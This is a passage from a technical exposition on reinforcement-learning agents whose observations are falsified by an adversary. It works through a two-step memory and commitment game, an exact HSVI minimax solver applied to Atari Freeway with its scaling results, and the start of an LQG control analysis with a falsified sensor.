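The same report after the same action can thus make the agent certain of state 3 or certain of state 2. An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still choose badly because it has assumed the wrong reporting rule. Suppose it expects the adversary to lie half the time in state 2, but the adversary always reports 3. It then assigns state 2 a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2 and plays C, which loses 1/2 on average, while B would break even.

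More lying doesn't always hurt the agent more. The adversary in the last row lies in both states, and its reports reveal the true state. It does better to tell the truth in state 3, because it can also report 3 when the true state is 2, so the agent can't be sure which state it is in.

An agent that assumes no particular rule must consider every value of $p$ from 0 to 1, since some allowed rule produces each of them. The tiger problem, which comes later, shows how to act on such a set of beliefs.

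### An adversary that cannot remember the first action

In state 2, a memoryless adversary does not know whether the agent played A or B to get there, so it must use the same $q_2$ in both cases.

Suppose for now that the agent knows the adversary's rule and responds as well as it can. After action A, a report of 1 is worth 0, because the agent can safely play C. A report of 2 arrives with probability $q_2/2$ and is worth 2, which contributes $q_2$ to the average. On a report of 3, playing B contributes $(1-q_2)-q_3$ and playing C contributes $-(1-q_2)/2$. Taking the better of the two gives the value of starting with A:

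$$v_A=\max\Big\{1-q_3,\ \frac{3q_2-1}{2}\Big\}.$$

After action B the possible states are 1 and 2, and now the ambiguous report is 2. The agent should again play B if its belief in state 2 is above 0.4. The same calculation gives

$$v_B=\max\Big\{q_1,\ \frac{2-3q_2}{2}\Big\}.$$

The adversary should always report 3 in state 3, so that $1-q_3 = 0$, and always report 2 in state 1, so that $q_1 = 0$. Its best choice of $q_2$ depends on whether the agent has played A or B. If the agent has played A, the adversary wants to report 3 often in state 2, and any $q_2$ up to 1/3 holds the agent to 0. If the agent has played B, the adversary is already reporting 2 in state 1, and it wants to report 2 in state 2 as well so that the two states look alike, which requires $q_2$ to be at least 2/3.

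No single value of $q_2$ meets both requirements. The terms $(3q_2-1)/2$ and $(2-3q_2)/2$ add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, and the agent can choose the first action that gives it the larger one. With $q_2=1/2$, both are 1/4. A memoryless adversary can therefore hold the agent to 1/4, but no lower. Kaplowitz and colleagues get the same figure by dividing the possible rules into four regions and finding the minimum in each.

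### An adversary that remembers one action

If the adversary can remember the agent's first action, it can report 3 in both possible states after A, and 2 in both possible states after B. Either way the report carries no information, so the agent's belief in state 2 stays at 1/2, and its best reply is to play B and break even.

The agent can guarantee an expected return of 0 against any adversary by playing B at the second step whatever the report. It then earns 2 in state 2 and loses 2 in the other possible state, each with probability 1/2. The value is therefore exactly 0, and the adversary gains 0.25 by remembering a single action.

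The adversary uses its memory to hide the truth both on the ring road and in this game. On the ring road, it had to remember its own coin toss to keep the sequence of false stops consistent. In this game, it remembers what the agent did, because that determines which two states the agent is trying to tell apart.

The rule that reports the same thing in both states is only one of many that achieve 0. The solver that Kaplowitz and colleagues wrote for one-sided games also arrives at a value of 0, but it returned a different rule. Under that rule, after A, the adversary reports state 2 truthfully one third of the time, which leaves the agent's belief at the 0.4 threshold whenever it sees a 3. The agent then earns a little from the truthful reports of state 2 and loses the same amount on the ambiguous reports of 3.

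### Separating memory from commitment

The 0.25 against a memoryless adversary is a min-max value, because the calculation let the agent respond to a reporting rule it already knew. If the agent must fix its policy first, what it can count on depends on whether the agent has memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues do not work out this case, and the calculations in the rest of this part and in the next are our own.

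Take a memoryless agent first. It may toss a fresh coin at each step, but at the second step it no longer knows whether it played A or B. Let $b_2$ and $b_3$ be the probabilities that it plays B on reports of 2 and 3, and let $m$ be the smaller of the two. In state 2, the adversary gives whichever report leads to B with probability $m$, and the agent earns $3m-1$ on average. In state 1 the adversary reports 2, and in state 3 it reports 3. The agent then plays B with probability at least $m$, and earns at most $-2m$. Whatever its first action was, the agent is in state 2 with probability 1/2 and in one of the others with probability 1/2, so its average is at most

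$$\tfrac12(3m-1)+\tfrac12(-2m)=\frac{m-1}{2}\le 0.$$

So a memoryless agent that commits first can guarantee only 0, even against a memoryless adversary. Giving the adversary memory would not lower this guarantee, because the worst adversary for a memoryless agent does not need memory.

An agent that remembers its first action can do better against a memoryless adversary. It starts with A or B with equal probability and then reads the reports in two different ways:

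- After A, it plays B on a report of 2 and C on a report of 1 or 3.
- After B, it plays B on a report of 3 and C on a report of 1 or 2.

The agent earns $(3q_2-1)/2$ on average after A and $(2-3q_2)/2$ after B. The average of these is 0.25 for any $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ the adversary chooses. A lie that hurts the agent after one first action helps it after the other, and the adversary does not know which action the agent took.

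| Agent | Adversary | Agent commits first | Adversary commits first |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Memoryless | Memoryless | 0 | 0.25 |
| Memoryless | Remembers | 0 | 0 |
| Remembers | Memoryless | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Remembers | Remembers | 0 | 0 |

The order of commitment matters only when neither player has memory. It matters then because the agent tosses a new coin for each action, so it can't link its second action to its first. If the agent could toss one coin before the game to pick between two memoryless policies, it would again guarantee 0.25, since each of the two readings above is memoryless once the first action is fixed. But it would have to remember the result of the toss, so it would no longer be memoryless.

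The gap also means that no pair of memoryless rules is a Nash equilibrium. Kaplowitz and colleagues list such a pair as "Markovian equilibrium strategies". The agent starts with A and then plays A, B or C on a report of 1, 2 or 3, respectively. The agent's rule is a best reply to the adversary's listed rule and earns 0.25 against it. But if the adversary switches to reporting 3 in state 2 and 1 in state 3, the agent plays C in state 2 and A in state 3, and its average falls to −1.5.

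McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) warn of this trap in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker could lie about its method to bait the agent into a policy that suits the attacker. They therefore treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy first and the attacker responds after seeing it. They show that the solution is also a Nash equilibrium when the attacker's only aim is to lower the agent's return, which fits the last row of the table. The result holds when both players can use their full history, and would be false for the first row.

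### The cost of assuming the wrong adversary

The agent that reads reports differently after A and after B is guaranteed 0.25 only if the adversary cannot remember the first action. In state 2, an adversary that knows the first action reports 3 after A and 2 after B. The agent then always plays C in state 2 and loses 1, while it earns 0 in the other states, so it averages −0.5. Always playing B at the second step would have guaranteed 0.

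If the agent thinks the adversary remembers with probability $w$, and expects the worst if it does, the risky policy earns $0.25(1-w)-0.5w$. This is positive only when $w$ is below 1/3, and it is hard to justify such confidence that the adversary forgets. McMahan and colleagues show how to compute the best attack on an agent that uses a finite history, and the adversary only has to track that same history. Here that is one action, which an adversary that can watch the agent well enough to falsify its reports can presumably remember.

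Always playing B also has a drawback, since the agent earns 0 even when nobody is attacking it. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that game-theoretic methods can make an agent too cautious because they assume that an adversary is always present. For example, the policy that Kaplowitz and colleagues' solver found for the agent with memory starts with A, then plays B on reports of 2 and 3, and averages 0 whether the reports are honest or false.

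In this game, though, the agent can get the same guarantee without playing cautiously. Suppose it starts with B, then plays C on a report of 1 and B on a report of 2 or 3. If the reports are true, it earns 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, for an average of 1, the most any agent could earn. At worst, the adversary reports 2 in state 1, and the agent loses 2 there and earns 2 in state 2, for an average of 0.

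Both policies are therefore optimal against an adversary with memory, but without an attack one earns 1 and the other earns 0. The solver optimizes only the worst case, so it does not distinguish between them. It could be made to choose, among the policies with the highest guarantee, the one that does best on honest reports. That would answer much of Belaire and colleagues' complaint here, although in other games the highest guarantee may require giving up some of the return earned without an attack.

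Starting with B is better because an honest report of 1 then identifies state 1, since the attacker cannot report 1 in state 2. After A, an honest report of 3 does not identify the state, because the attacker can also report 3 in state 2. An agent can thus protect itself partly by choosing where it will have to rely on doubtful information. McMahan and colleagues illustrate this with a 10-by-10 grid that has lava in some cells, where the attacker can act only in two corner regions. The best route without an attack earns 3 but passes through one of these regions, where false position reports can lead the agent into lava for a return of −100. Their defence finds a route between the two regions that still earns 3 under the strongest attack.

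### Acting without knowing the true belief

As on the ring road, the agent needs to know the reporting rule to update its belief, but the adversary picks that rule to exploit the agent's policy, which depends on the belief. Trying to determine either the rule or the policy first can therefore lead to circular reasoning.

Suppose the agent starts with A and then trusts the reports, playing B after a report of 2 and C after a report of 3. The adversary's best reply is to report 3 in state 2. An agent that learns of this lowers its belief that the state is 3 after a report of 3 to 1/2, and switches to B. But once the agent plays B after both reports, the adversary loses nothing by reporting state 2 truthfully. If it does, a report of 3 again means state 3, and C is again the agent's best action.

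An equilibrium resolves this circularity by requiring each rule to be a best reply to the other. After A, the adversary must report 3 every time in state 3 and at least two thirds of the time in state 2, while the agent responds to a 3 with B. The agent's belief on seeing a 3 is then between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on which equilibrium rule the adversary uses. The agent cannot tell which rule that is, but B is a best action under all of them.

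Even an agent that knew the equilibrium belief could not rely on it alone. If the adversary uses the rule that puts the belief at exactly 0.4, B and C look equally good to the agent. But if the agent chooses C, the adversary can switch to always reporting 3 and limit the agent to −0.5. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020) uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, to show that a player can become predictable if it merely picks some best action for its current belief.

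The agent can fix this by remembering a minimum return for each state it might be in, as well as a belief. For example, the policy that starts with B commits, after the first step, to earning at least −2 if the state is 1 and at least 2 if the state is 2, which averages 0. Suppose the report is 2 and the agent wrongly assumes that it faces the best memoryless adversary, with $q_1=0$ and $q_2=1/2$. Its belief in state 2 is then 1/3, and based on that belief alone it would play A or C. Either would earn −1 in state 2 and break the commitment to earn 2 there, so the agent plays B. When the report is 1, every action meets the commitment of −2, so the agent can pick C and earn 0.

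Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, turn this into an algorithm for one-sided games in which the less informed player observes the world through a neural network. A calculation before play gives lists of returns that the agent can secure from each state. At every step of play, the agent solves a linear program to find the action probabilities with the highest guaranteed return, averaged over the current belief. It considers only probabilities that keep the commitment for every state the belief includes. The solution also gives new commitments for the next step, one set for each possible action and observation.

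The agent still updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using an assumed strategy for the opponent because it doesn't know the real one. Yan and colleagues assume that the opponent picks each of its actions with equal probability. This is almost certainly wrong, but it ensures that the true state always has positive probability in the belief, so the program always includes that state. They prove that the agent's expected return stays within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value against every opponent. This guarantee comes from the commitments, which hold state by state, so a wrong belief can make the agent miss a higher return but can't bring its return below the guarantee.

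Kaplowitz and colleagues use the same construction in their solver, and their proof also never requires the agent to know the current belief. The adversary, by contrast, sees the state and knows the rule it has been using, so it can calculate the correct belief at every step, and its optimal strategy relies on doing so.

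## Atari Freeway solved exactly: computing the minimax value

The two-step game was small enough to solve by hand. In a longer game, the best response to a report can depend on every earlier report and action, so the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. Kaplowitz and colleagues wrote a solver that computes the minimax value numerically when both players have memory. After checking it on the two-step game, they applied it to a short stretch of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken must cross a busy road.

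### Why the solver looks for an equilibrium

The goal is to find the agent policy with the highest guaranteed return, but the solver searches for a Nash equilibrium. With a fixed start distribution and unlimited memory, both give the same policies.

To see why, take an equilibrium in which the agent plays $\pi^\circ$, the adversary plays $\nu^\circ$ and the agent's return is $v$. Since the adversary can't gain by changing its rule, $\pi^\circ$ guarantees $v$. Since the agent can't gain by changing its policy, $\nu^\circ$ holds every policy to at most $v$, so no policy guarantees more. If another policy also guarantees $v$, it therefore earns exactly $v$ against $\nu^\circ$. Neither side can gain by changing its play, so that policy and $\nu^\circ$ also form an equilibrium.

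This argument requires that an equilibrium exists. In a game with finitely many steps, each player has finitely many complete plans, where a plan lists an action for every possible history. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then gives an equilibrium in which each player picks a plan at random before the game. A policy instead randomizes its actions during the game. Kuhn proved in 1953 that this makes no difference for a player who remembers everything it has seen and done, but it does matter for a player without memory, as the two-step game showed.

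Kaplowitz and colleagues approximate an endless game by cutting it off after $N$ steps. If no reward exceeds $\bar R$ in absolute value, the rewards after the cut are worth at most $\gamma^N\bar R/(1-\gamma)$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. They show that some sequence of equilibria of these shortened games converges to an equilibrium of the endless game as $N$ grows.

### Splitting each step in two

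*Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* defines one-sided games so that both players move at the same time and the less informed player receives an observation afterwards. In a state-adversarial MDP, the agent instead sees the report before it acts. Kaplowitz and colleagues remove this difference by splitting every step into a reporting half-step and an acting half-step.

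When the shuttle is at stop 1, the adversary uses the reporting half-step to pick a report from $B(1)$, say "2", while the shuttle has only a dummy move that does nothing. The game then moves to a placeholder state $\bar 1$, where the shuttle is still at stop 1 but has received its report. In the acting half-step, the shuttle picks a docking manoeuvre and the adversary makes a dummy move. The manoeuvre and the true stop determine the reward, and the shuttle drives on to stop 2. It also receives a blank observation, which signals the start of a new reporting half-step.

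Discounting has to change too, because the new game has two half-steps for every step of the old one. Its discount factor is $\beta=\sqrt\gamma$. The reward of step $t$ arrives in half-step $2t+1$, counting from 0, so it would lose one factor of $\beta$ too many. Dividing every reward by $\beta$ corrects this:

$$\beta^{2t+1}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)}{\beta}=\beta^{2t}R(s,a)=\gamma^tR(s,a).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, $\beta$ is about 0.949 and a correct docking gives a reward of 1.054 instead of 1. After discounting, the first docking is again worth 1 and the next is worth 0.9.

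The standard one-sided game lets each player use any of its actions in any state. Here the adversary must stay within $B(s)$, and each player must make its dummy move on the other player's turn. Such restrictions could leak information. If the agent had an action in only one of two states that look the same to it, it could tell them apart by checking which actions are available. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore require the agent to have the same actions in all states it cannot tell apart. The dummy moves meet this requirement because the agent always knows which half-step it is in.

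Each policy in the original problem now corresponds to exactly one policy in the split game, with the same return. An equilibrium accurate to within $\epsilon$ in the split game is equally accurate in the original.

### Values as functions of the belief

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons introduced for POMDPs in 2004, can solve the split game. Its extension to games grew out of pursuit problems, in which a team of pursuers cannot see the evader but the evader knows where they are. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) gave the first algorithm that provably converges to the value of such a game when it has no fixed end. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) extended HSVI to one-sided games in general. The full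 account, with proofs and a way to play the resulting strategies, appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

One-sided information makes the problem much easier because an adversary that sees the states, reports and actions can work out the agent's belief. If neither player saw everything, the agent would have to form beliefs about the adversary's beliefs, which would concern the agent's beliefs, and so on. A real attacker may see less, for instance because it can't observe the agent's actions. The agent's guarantee still holds against such an attacker, though a better guarantee might have been possible. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to games in which both players have partial information.

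HSVI works with beliefs, and relies on a fact that Horák and Bošanský proved for pursuit games. Fix the agent's policy and let the adversary respond. The adversary sees the true starting state, so it can choose its best response separately for each one. If the policy guarantees $\alpha(s)$ from state $s$, then under a starting belief $b$ it guarantees

$$\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

The list of numbers $\alpha(s)$, one per state, is called an alpha-vector. In the three-state problem, always staying has the alpha-vector $(0,100,100)$, while moving once and then staying has $(100,99,0)$. An alpha-vector can be much shorter than a description of the policy. In one pursuit example, the pursuer's best policy is to move to each of three places with equal probability in every round. Writing this policy as a lottery over complete plans takes exponentially many plans, but a single alpha-vector describes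 its value.

The value of the game at $b$ is the highest guarantee that any policy offers there. This value is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, which means that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Convexity also follows from the fact that an agent can ignore information. If a coin decides which of two beliefs describes the start, an agent that sees the coin can ignore it, so it can do at least as well as one that doesn't see it.

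Because the value function is convex, the solver can bound the value at every belief using only a few calculations. Any collection of alpha-vectors gives a lower bound, since the agent can pick the best of the policies they represent. For the upper bound, the solver stores a set of beliefs, each with an upper bound on its value. By convexity, the value at a mixture of stored beliefs is at most the same mixture of their upper bounds.

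In the three-state problem, an agent that knows where it starts can earn 100, so the upper bound is 100 at each of the three certain beliefs. At the uniform belief the value is 66.7. A belief of 1/2 on state 1 and 1/4 on each of the others is a mixture of 3/4 of the uniform belief and 1/4 of certainty in state 1, so its value is at most $0.75\times66.7+0.25\times100=75$. Moving once and then staying guarantees $0.5\times100+0.25\times99=74.75$. Two alpha-vectors and four points therefore bound the value at this belief to within 0.25, without solving for it directly.

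### The small game at each belief

To improve the bounds, the solver looks one half-step ahead. Let $V$ be an estimate of the value of every belief. The Bellman operator $H$ replaces it by

$$[HV](b)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat R]+\beta\sum_{a,o}\Pr(a,o)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big),$$

where $\hat R$ is the rescaled reward and $b_{a,o}$ is the agent's belief after it plays $a$ and observes $o$. This is a small zero-sum game about the present half-step alone, with $V$ standing in for the future. The agent chooses one set of action probabilities $\pi$, because it doesn't know the state, while the adversary chooses a separate set for each state. Like the operator for a fixed policy in the three-state problem, $H$ is a contraction, so repeating it leads to the true values from any starting estimate.

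In the split game, only one player has a real choice at any time. Putting an acting half-step after a reporting half-step gives an equation for a whole step of the original problem:

$$V(b)=\min_\nu\sum_r\Pr(r)\,\max_a\Big[\sum_s b_r(s)R(s,a)+\gamma V(b_r^a)\Big].$$

Here $b_r$ is the belief after report $r$, and $b_r^a$ is the belief after action $a$ has moved the state. The adversary's rule $\nu$ splits the agent's belief into one new belief per report, and these average to the old belief. Since the value is convex, this split cannot hurt the agent on average. The adversary therefore wants its reports to reveal as little as the report sets allow.

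A computer can find the best reporting rule by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. At first sight the problem isn't linear, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the report. But the equation also multiplies the value of each report by that same probability, and the two cancel. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, write out the adversary's program for a general one-sided game. For a reporting half-step it reduces to

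$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad &\beta\sum_r v_r\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{r\in B(s)}x(s,r)=b(s)\quad\text{for every }s,\\ &v_r\ \ge\ \sum_s x(s,r)\,\alpha(\bar s)\quad\text{for every }r\text{ and every stored }\alpha,\\ &x(s,r)\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

The variable $x(s,r)$ is the joint probability that the state is $s$ and the report is $r$. The first constraint requires the adversary to give some allowed report in every state. The second lets the agent answer each report with the best stored alpha-vector for that report.

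Suppose the shuttle has one docking left and is equally likely to be at stop 1 or stop 2. Its two sensible manoeuvres have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the adversary tells the truth, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both 1/2 and add up to 1. If it reports "2" at both stops, $v_2=1/2$ and the other terms are 0. The program's solution is this second rule, which halves the shuttle's chance of docking correctly.

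Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. The dual here describes how the agent should mix the stored alpha-vectors after each report. This mixture gives a new alpha-vector, which the solver adds to the lower bound. For the upper bound, the solver computes $[HV](b)$ from the stored points and adds the result as a new point at $b$.

### Which beliefs to examine, and when to stop

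There are infinitely many beliefs, and most never arise in good play. HSVI examines only beliefs that the players might reach from the start and that still contribute to the gap between the bounds.

Each round begins at the starting belief. The solver works out the small game twice, once with the upper bound $V_U$ as its estimate of the future and once with the lower bound $V_L$. It takes the agent's strategy from the upper-bound game and the adversary's from the lower-bound game, so each player acts on the estimate that is more favourable to it. If they play these strategies against each other, then

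$$[HV_U](b)-[HV_L](b)\ \le\ \beta\sum_{a,o}\Pr(a,o)\,\big(V_U-V_L\big)(b_{a,o}).$$

The immediate rewards are the same in both games, so they cancel and leave only the gaps at the next beliefs. A wide gap at $b$ must therefore come from a wide gap at one of those beliefs.

Deeper in the game, discounting makes errors matter less, so the solver tolerates a wider gap there. At depth $t$ it accepts a gap of $\rho(t)$, where

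$$\rho(0)=\epsilon,\qquad \rho(t+1)=\frac{\rho(t)-2\delta D}{\beta}.$$

The excess of a gap is the amount by which it exceeds $\rho(t)$. For each possible pair of action and observation, the solver multiplies the probability of the pair by the excess at the belief that follows. It moves to the belief with the largest product and repeats this there. When no next belief has a positive excess, it goes back up the path and updates the bounds at every belief it visited. It repeats these rounds until the gap at the starting belief is at most $\epsilon$.

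The version for POMDPs has no $2\delta D$ term, because in a POMDP the next belief depends only on the agent's action and on chance. In a game, the adversary can keep changing its rule slightly to steer the agent to beliefs very close, but not identical, to ones the solver has finished with, and this could go on forever. The solver therefore closes the gap between its bounds a little further than it otherwise would. Here $D$ is a small distance between beliefs, and $\delta$ is half the difference between the largest and smallest possible returns, which limits how fast either bound can change from one belief to the next. With the extra margin, finishing one belief also finishes every belief within $D$ of it. Only finitely many beliefs can all lie more than $D$ apart, so the search must end.

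The proof is little help in estimating how long that takes. It requires $D<(1-\beta)\epsilon/(2\delta)$, which is less than about $2.5\times10^{-9}$ when $\gamma=0.999$, rewards are between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon=0.01$. Even with only a few states, the number of beliefs that far apart is enormous. Kaplowitz and colleagues report that the solver converges far sooner in practice.

The method fails when the discount factor is exactly 1, because $H$ is then no longer a contraction. For short undiscounted games, Kaplowitz and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999 and add a final state where nothing more happens. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (2021) instead handles undiscounted games directly, by solving a series of depth-limited versions.

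### Freeway with two possible starts

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up, moves it down or waits, and earns a point each time it crosses the road. Kaplowitz and colleagues let the agent choose an action once every 30 frames, or half a second, and end the game after 12 choices. The game therefore lasts six seconds instead of the usual little over two minutes. Good players score about 34 points in a full game, so six seconds is enough for roughly one crossing.

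The solver needs a complete table of states and transitions. Kaplowitz and colleagues built one by listing everything that can happen within the 12 choices, then merging states that behave identically. Without merging, the table would have to cover at least the $3^{12}=531{,}441$ possible sequences of three actions over 12 steps.

In the first attempt, the adversary could do no harm. With the default settings, the game always begins in the same way, so the agent could find a fixed sequence of actions that was optimal whatever the screen showed, as an agent with a known start can in the three-state problem.

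Kaplowitz and colleagues made the starting state uncertain so that observations would matter. They let the game run for random lengths of time before handing it to the agent, and searched the resulting states for two with similar screens. The agent starts in one of these two states, each with probability 1/2, and isn't told which. The adversary can report any state whose screen is within a distance of 500 of the true screen. The two starting screens are 486.7 apart, so the adversary can report either starting state as the other.

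This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 500 spread evenly over the whole screen changes each pixel by 2.73 brightness levels, which is hard to see. But the limit applies only to the total, so 25 pixels could each change by 100 levels. The robust training tests described earlier allowed each pixel to change by at most 5 levels, which would rule out such a change. The two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable, even when the average change per pixel is similar.

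The value falls from 0.857 with no adversary to 0.817 with an adversary and memory on both sides, a loss of about 5%. The solver bounds the second value between 0.816584 and 0.816861, so the search uncertainty is less than 0.0003. Discounting has a larger effect and could lower the values by up to about 1%, since a point earned on the last of the 12 steps counts for $0.999^{11}\approx0.989$. This hardly affects the comparison between them because the same discount applies to each.

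The loss of 5% also leaves out a weakness of trained agents. A neural network that plays Freeway can fail because of pixel changes that carry no information about the game. The agent in this calculation cannot fail that way, because the adversary may only report states that the game can produce and the agent's policy is in effect a table with an entry for every history. The 5% measures only how much the agent loses because it cannot be sure which state it is in.

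### How much memory contributes

Kaplowitz and colleagues find a value of 0.759 when neither player has memory. This figure comes from an approximate method, so it has no bounds like those for 0.817. They conclude that memory helps the agent detect the adversary's manipulation.

The agent and the adversary both gain memory, so the difference of 0.058 does not measure the effect of the agent's memory alone. Separating the two effects would require the value for an agent with memory against an adversary without it. That value would be at least 0.817, because taking memory away from the adversary can never hurt the agent. If the approximate figure is accurate, the agent's memory is therefore worth at least 0.058 against a memoryless adversary.

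Kaplowitz and colleagues add that in theory, giving memory to both players could move the value in either direction. The value can fall only if the comparison starts from a min-max value, as it did in the two-step game. If the memoryless agent commits first instead, only the agent can benefit from the added memory.

We also can't tell from the values what the agent uses its memory for. It might notice inconsistent reports, as the shuttle did, or it might only count its own moves, as in the three-state problem. Testing an agent that remembers its own actions but not past reports could distinguish these explanations.

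The test shows that memory can matter in a real game, but not how often it does. Kaplowitz and colleagues chose the two starting states because their screens were close enough to confuse. Most pairs of states might be easier to tell apart, and a longer game would give the agent more time to find out where it is.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested how the solver scales on randomly generated games with four actions, in which the adversary can report the true state or either of its neighbours. They ran five games at each depth from 2 to 8, stopping each run when the gap fell below 0.01. The table also includes a separate test at depth 10.

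| Steps | States | Rounds of search | Time (seconds) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 23 | 6 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | 743 | 28 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 257 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 2,564 | 52.49 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 18,000 | 2,200 |

From depth 4 on, every two extra steps multiply the number of states by about 16, which is four actions squared. The solving time grows faster. Kaplowitz and colleagues report that it increases by a factor of 20 to 30 for every two steps, but in their figures the factor rises from about 18 between depths 4 and 6 to 42 between depths 8 and 10. The solver runs more rounds in a deeper game, and each round takes longer. Solving times vary a lot between individual games, with a standard deviation of 21 seconds at depth 8.

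The underlying cause is the number of histories, which can grow by a factor of up to $km$ at each step, given $k$ possible reports and $m$ actions. An agent with memory may need a different response to each history, and different histories usually lead to different beliefs. The solver can skip histories that don't affect the gap at the start, but in a random game few histories are alike, so it can skip few of them.

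Memory becomes the limit before time does. Solving the depth-10 game took 37 minutes on one laptop core but used 8.6 gigabytes of memory. If both kept growing at their current rates, depth 12 would take about a day and need roughly 140 gigabytes.

Freeway also has 12 steps, yet the solver finished it in 2.07 seconds. Different sequences of moves in Freeway often lead to the same position, so the number of distinct situations grows much more slowly than the number of histories. After merging, the game has 5,242 information partitions, which are groups of states that the solver treats separately because the agent can tell one group from another. The random games of depth 8 have 87,375.

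Earlier experiments had shown that the number of states in a game is a poor guide to its difficulty. Horák and colleagues tested their 2017 solver on games in which defenders patrol two zones that an intruder must cross. A game with 4,656 states took up to 27 minutes to solve, while one with 964 states took 3.5 hours. The smaller game had one defender in the first zone instead of two, which made it harder to decide where to look.

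### Approximations for longer games

A full game of Freeway at the same pace has about 270 steps, far too many for the exact method unless almost all of the game's histories merge. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest several ways to extend the method, including limited-depth search and neural networks that learn to estimate values through self-play. With these approaches, the true value would no longer be guaranteed to lie between two computed bounds.

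A limited search can still give correct bounds on the minimax value if the solver stops after a few steps and uses the smallest and largest possible future returns instead of an estimate. With little discounting, however, these bounds would be too wide to be of much use. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the steps after the first 12 are worth up to $0.99^{12}\times100\approx89$ out of a possible 100. A learned estimate would probably be much closer to the true value, but its error would be unknown.

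Another approach, which Horák and colleagues used in 2019, is to simplify the belief. They studied a computer network in which an attacker takes over one machine after another. A state is the set of machines the attacker controls, so a network of 20 machines has 262,145 states, and the defender's belief needs a probability for each. They replaced this belief with 20 numbers, the probability that the attacker controls each machine. Many different beliefs share the same 20 numbers, and the method lets the attacker choose whichever is worst for the defender.

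This can only lower the computed value, so the exact solution of the simplified game is a lower bound on the value of the original, which is the more useful of the two bounds for a defender. The method no longer shows how much better the defender could do. Where the exact solver could still be used for comparison, the loss was below 1% and the new method was orders of magnitude faster. A similar summary might work for false reports about a robot with many joints or a road with many cars, if the agent's decisions depend mainly on the probabilities for each part rather than on correlations between parts.

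## A linear system with a falsified sensor: beliefs in closed form

The Freeway solver needs a finite list of states. Many control problems have no such list, because the state is a continuous quantity, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. The belief is then a curve over infinitely many possible states. In one classical case, two numbers describe the whole curve, and Li, Dán and Liu (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of LQG Control under Adversarial Attack*, let an adversary falsify the sensor in that case. (This is not the Li of CAR-DQN.)

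The case is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control:

$$s_{t+1}=\alpha s_t+\beta a_t+z_t,\qquad R(s_t,a_t)=-\theta s_t^2-\phi a_t^2.$$

The next state is a linear function of the state and the action, plus noise. The reward is quadratic, so the agent's goal is to keep the state near 0 without acting more than necessary. "Gaussian" means that the starting state and the noise $z_t$ follow normal distributions, and the noise has mean 0 and variance $\omega^2$. In Li and colleagues' numerical example, $\alpha=-0.5$, $\beta=-1.5$, $\omega^2=1$, $\theta=2$ and $\phi=1$. Apart from the noise, the state then halves and changes sign at every step if the agent doesn't act.

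### What the adversary may do

The adversary sees $s_t$, and the agent sees only the report

$$r_t=k_ts_t+n_t,$$

where $n_t$ is normal noise with mean 0 and variance $\delta_t^2$. The adversary picks the scale $k_t$ and the noise variance. A scale of 1 without noise is an honest report, and a scale of −1 reverses the sign.

Both players know the constants of the system, and the adversary also knows the agent's belief. The adversary chooses $k_t$ and $\delta_t^2$ based on that belief, not the current state, so it has less freedom than the adversary in a state-adversarial MDP, which can choose a different false observation for each state. After the agent acts, the adversary reveals both values. Li and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption and compare it to a shell game in which the operator shows where the pellet was after each round.

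Lying costs the adversary nothing, but it has to respect two limits. The scale must stay within a given range, and the report must carry a minimum of information:

$$\frac{k^2\sigma^2+\delta^2}{\delta^2}\ge\lambda>1,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the agent's belief. Game theorists call costless messages cheap talk. In a signalling game, by contrast, the message itself enters the players' costs, as *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria* (2017) explains. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, study a game where lying does have a price. Two spacecraft chase each other and can jam each other's sensors, at a cost that grows with the square of the jamming signal.

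### The belief after a false report

Suppose for now that the agent knows $k$ and $\delta^2$, and that its belief before the report is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies the density of each possible state by the density of the report in that state:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cdot\exp\Big(-\frac{(r-ks)^2}{2\delta^2}\Big).$$

The combined exponent is still quadratic in $s$, so the new belief is normal too. Collecting the terms in $s^2$ and $s$ gives its variance and mean:

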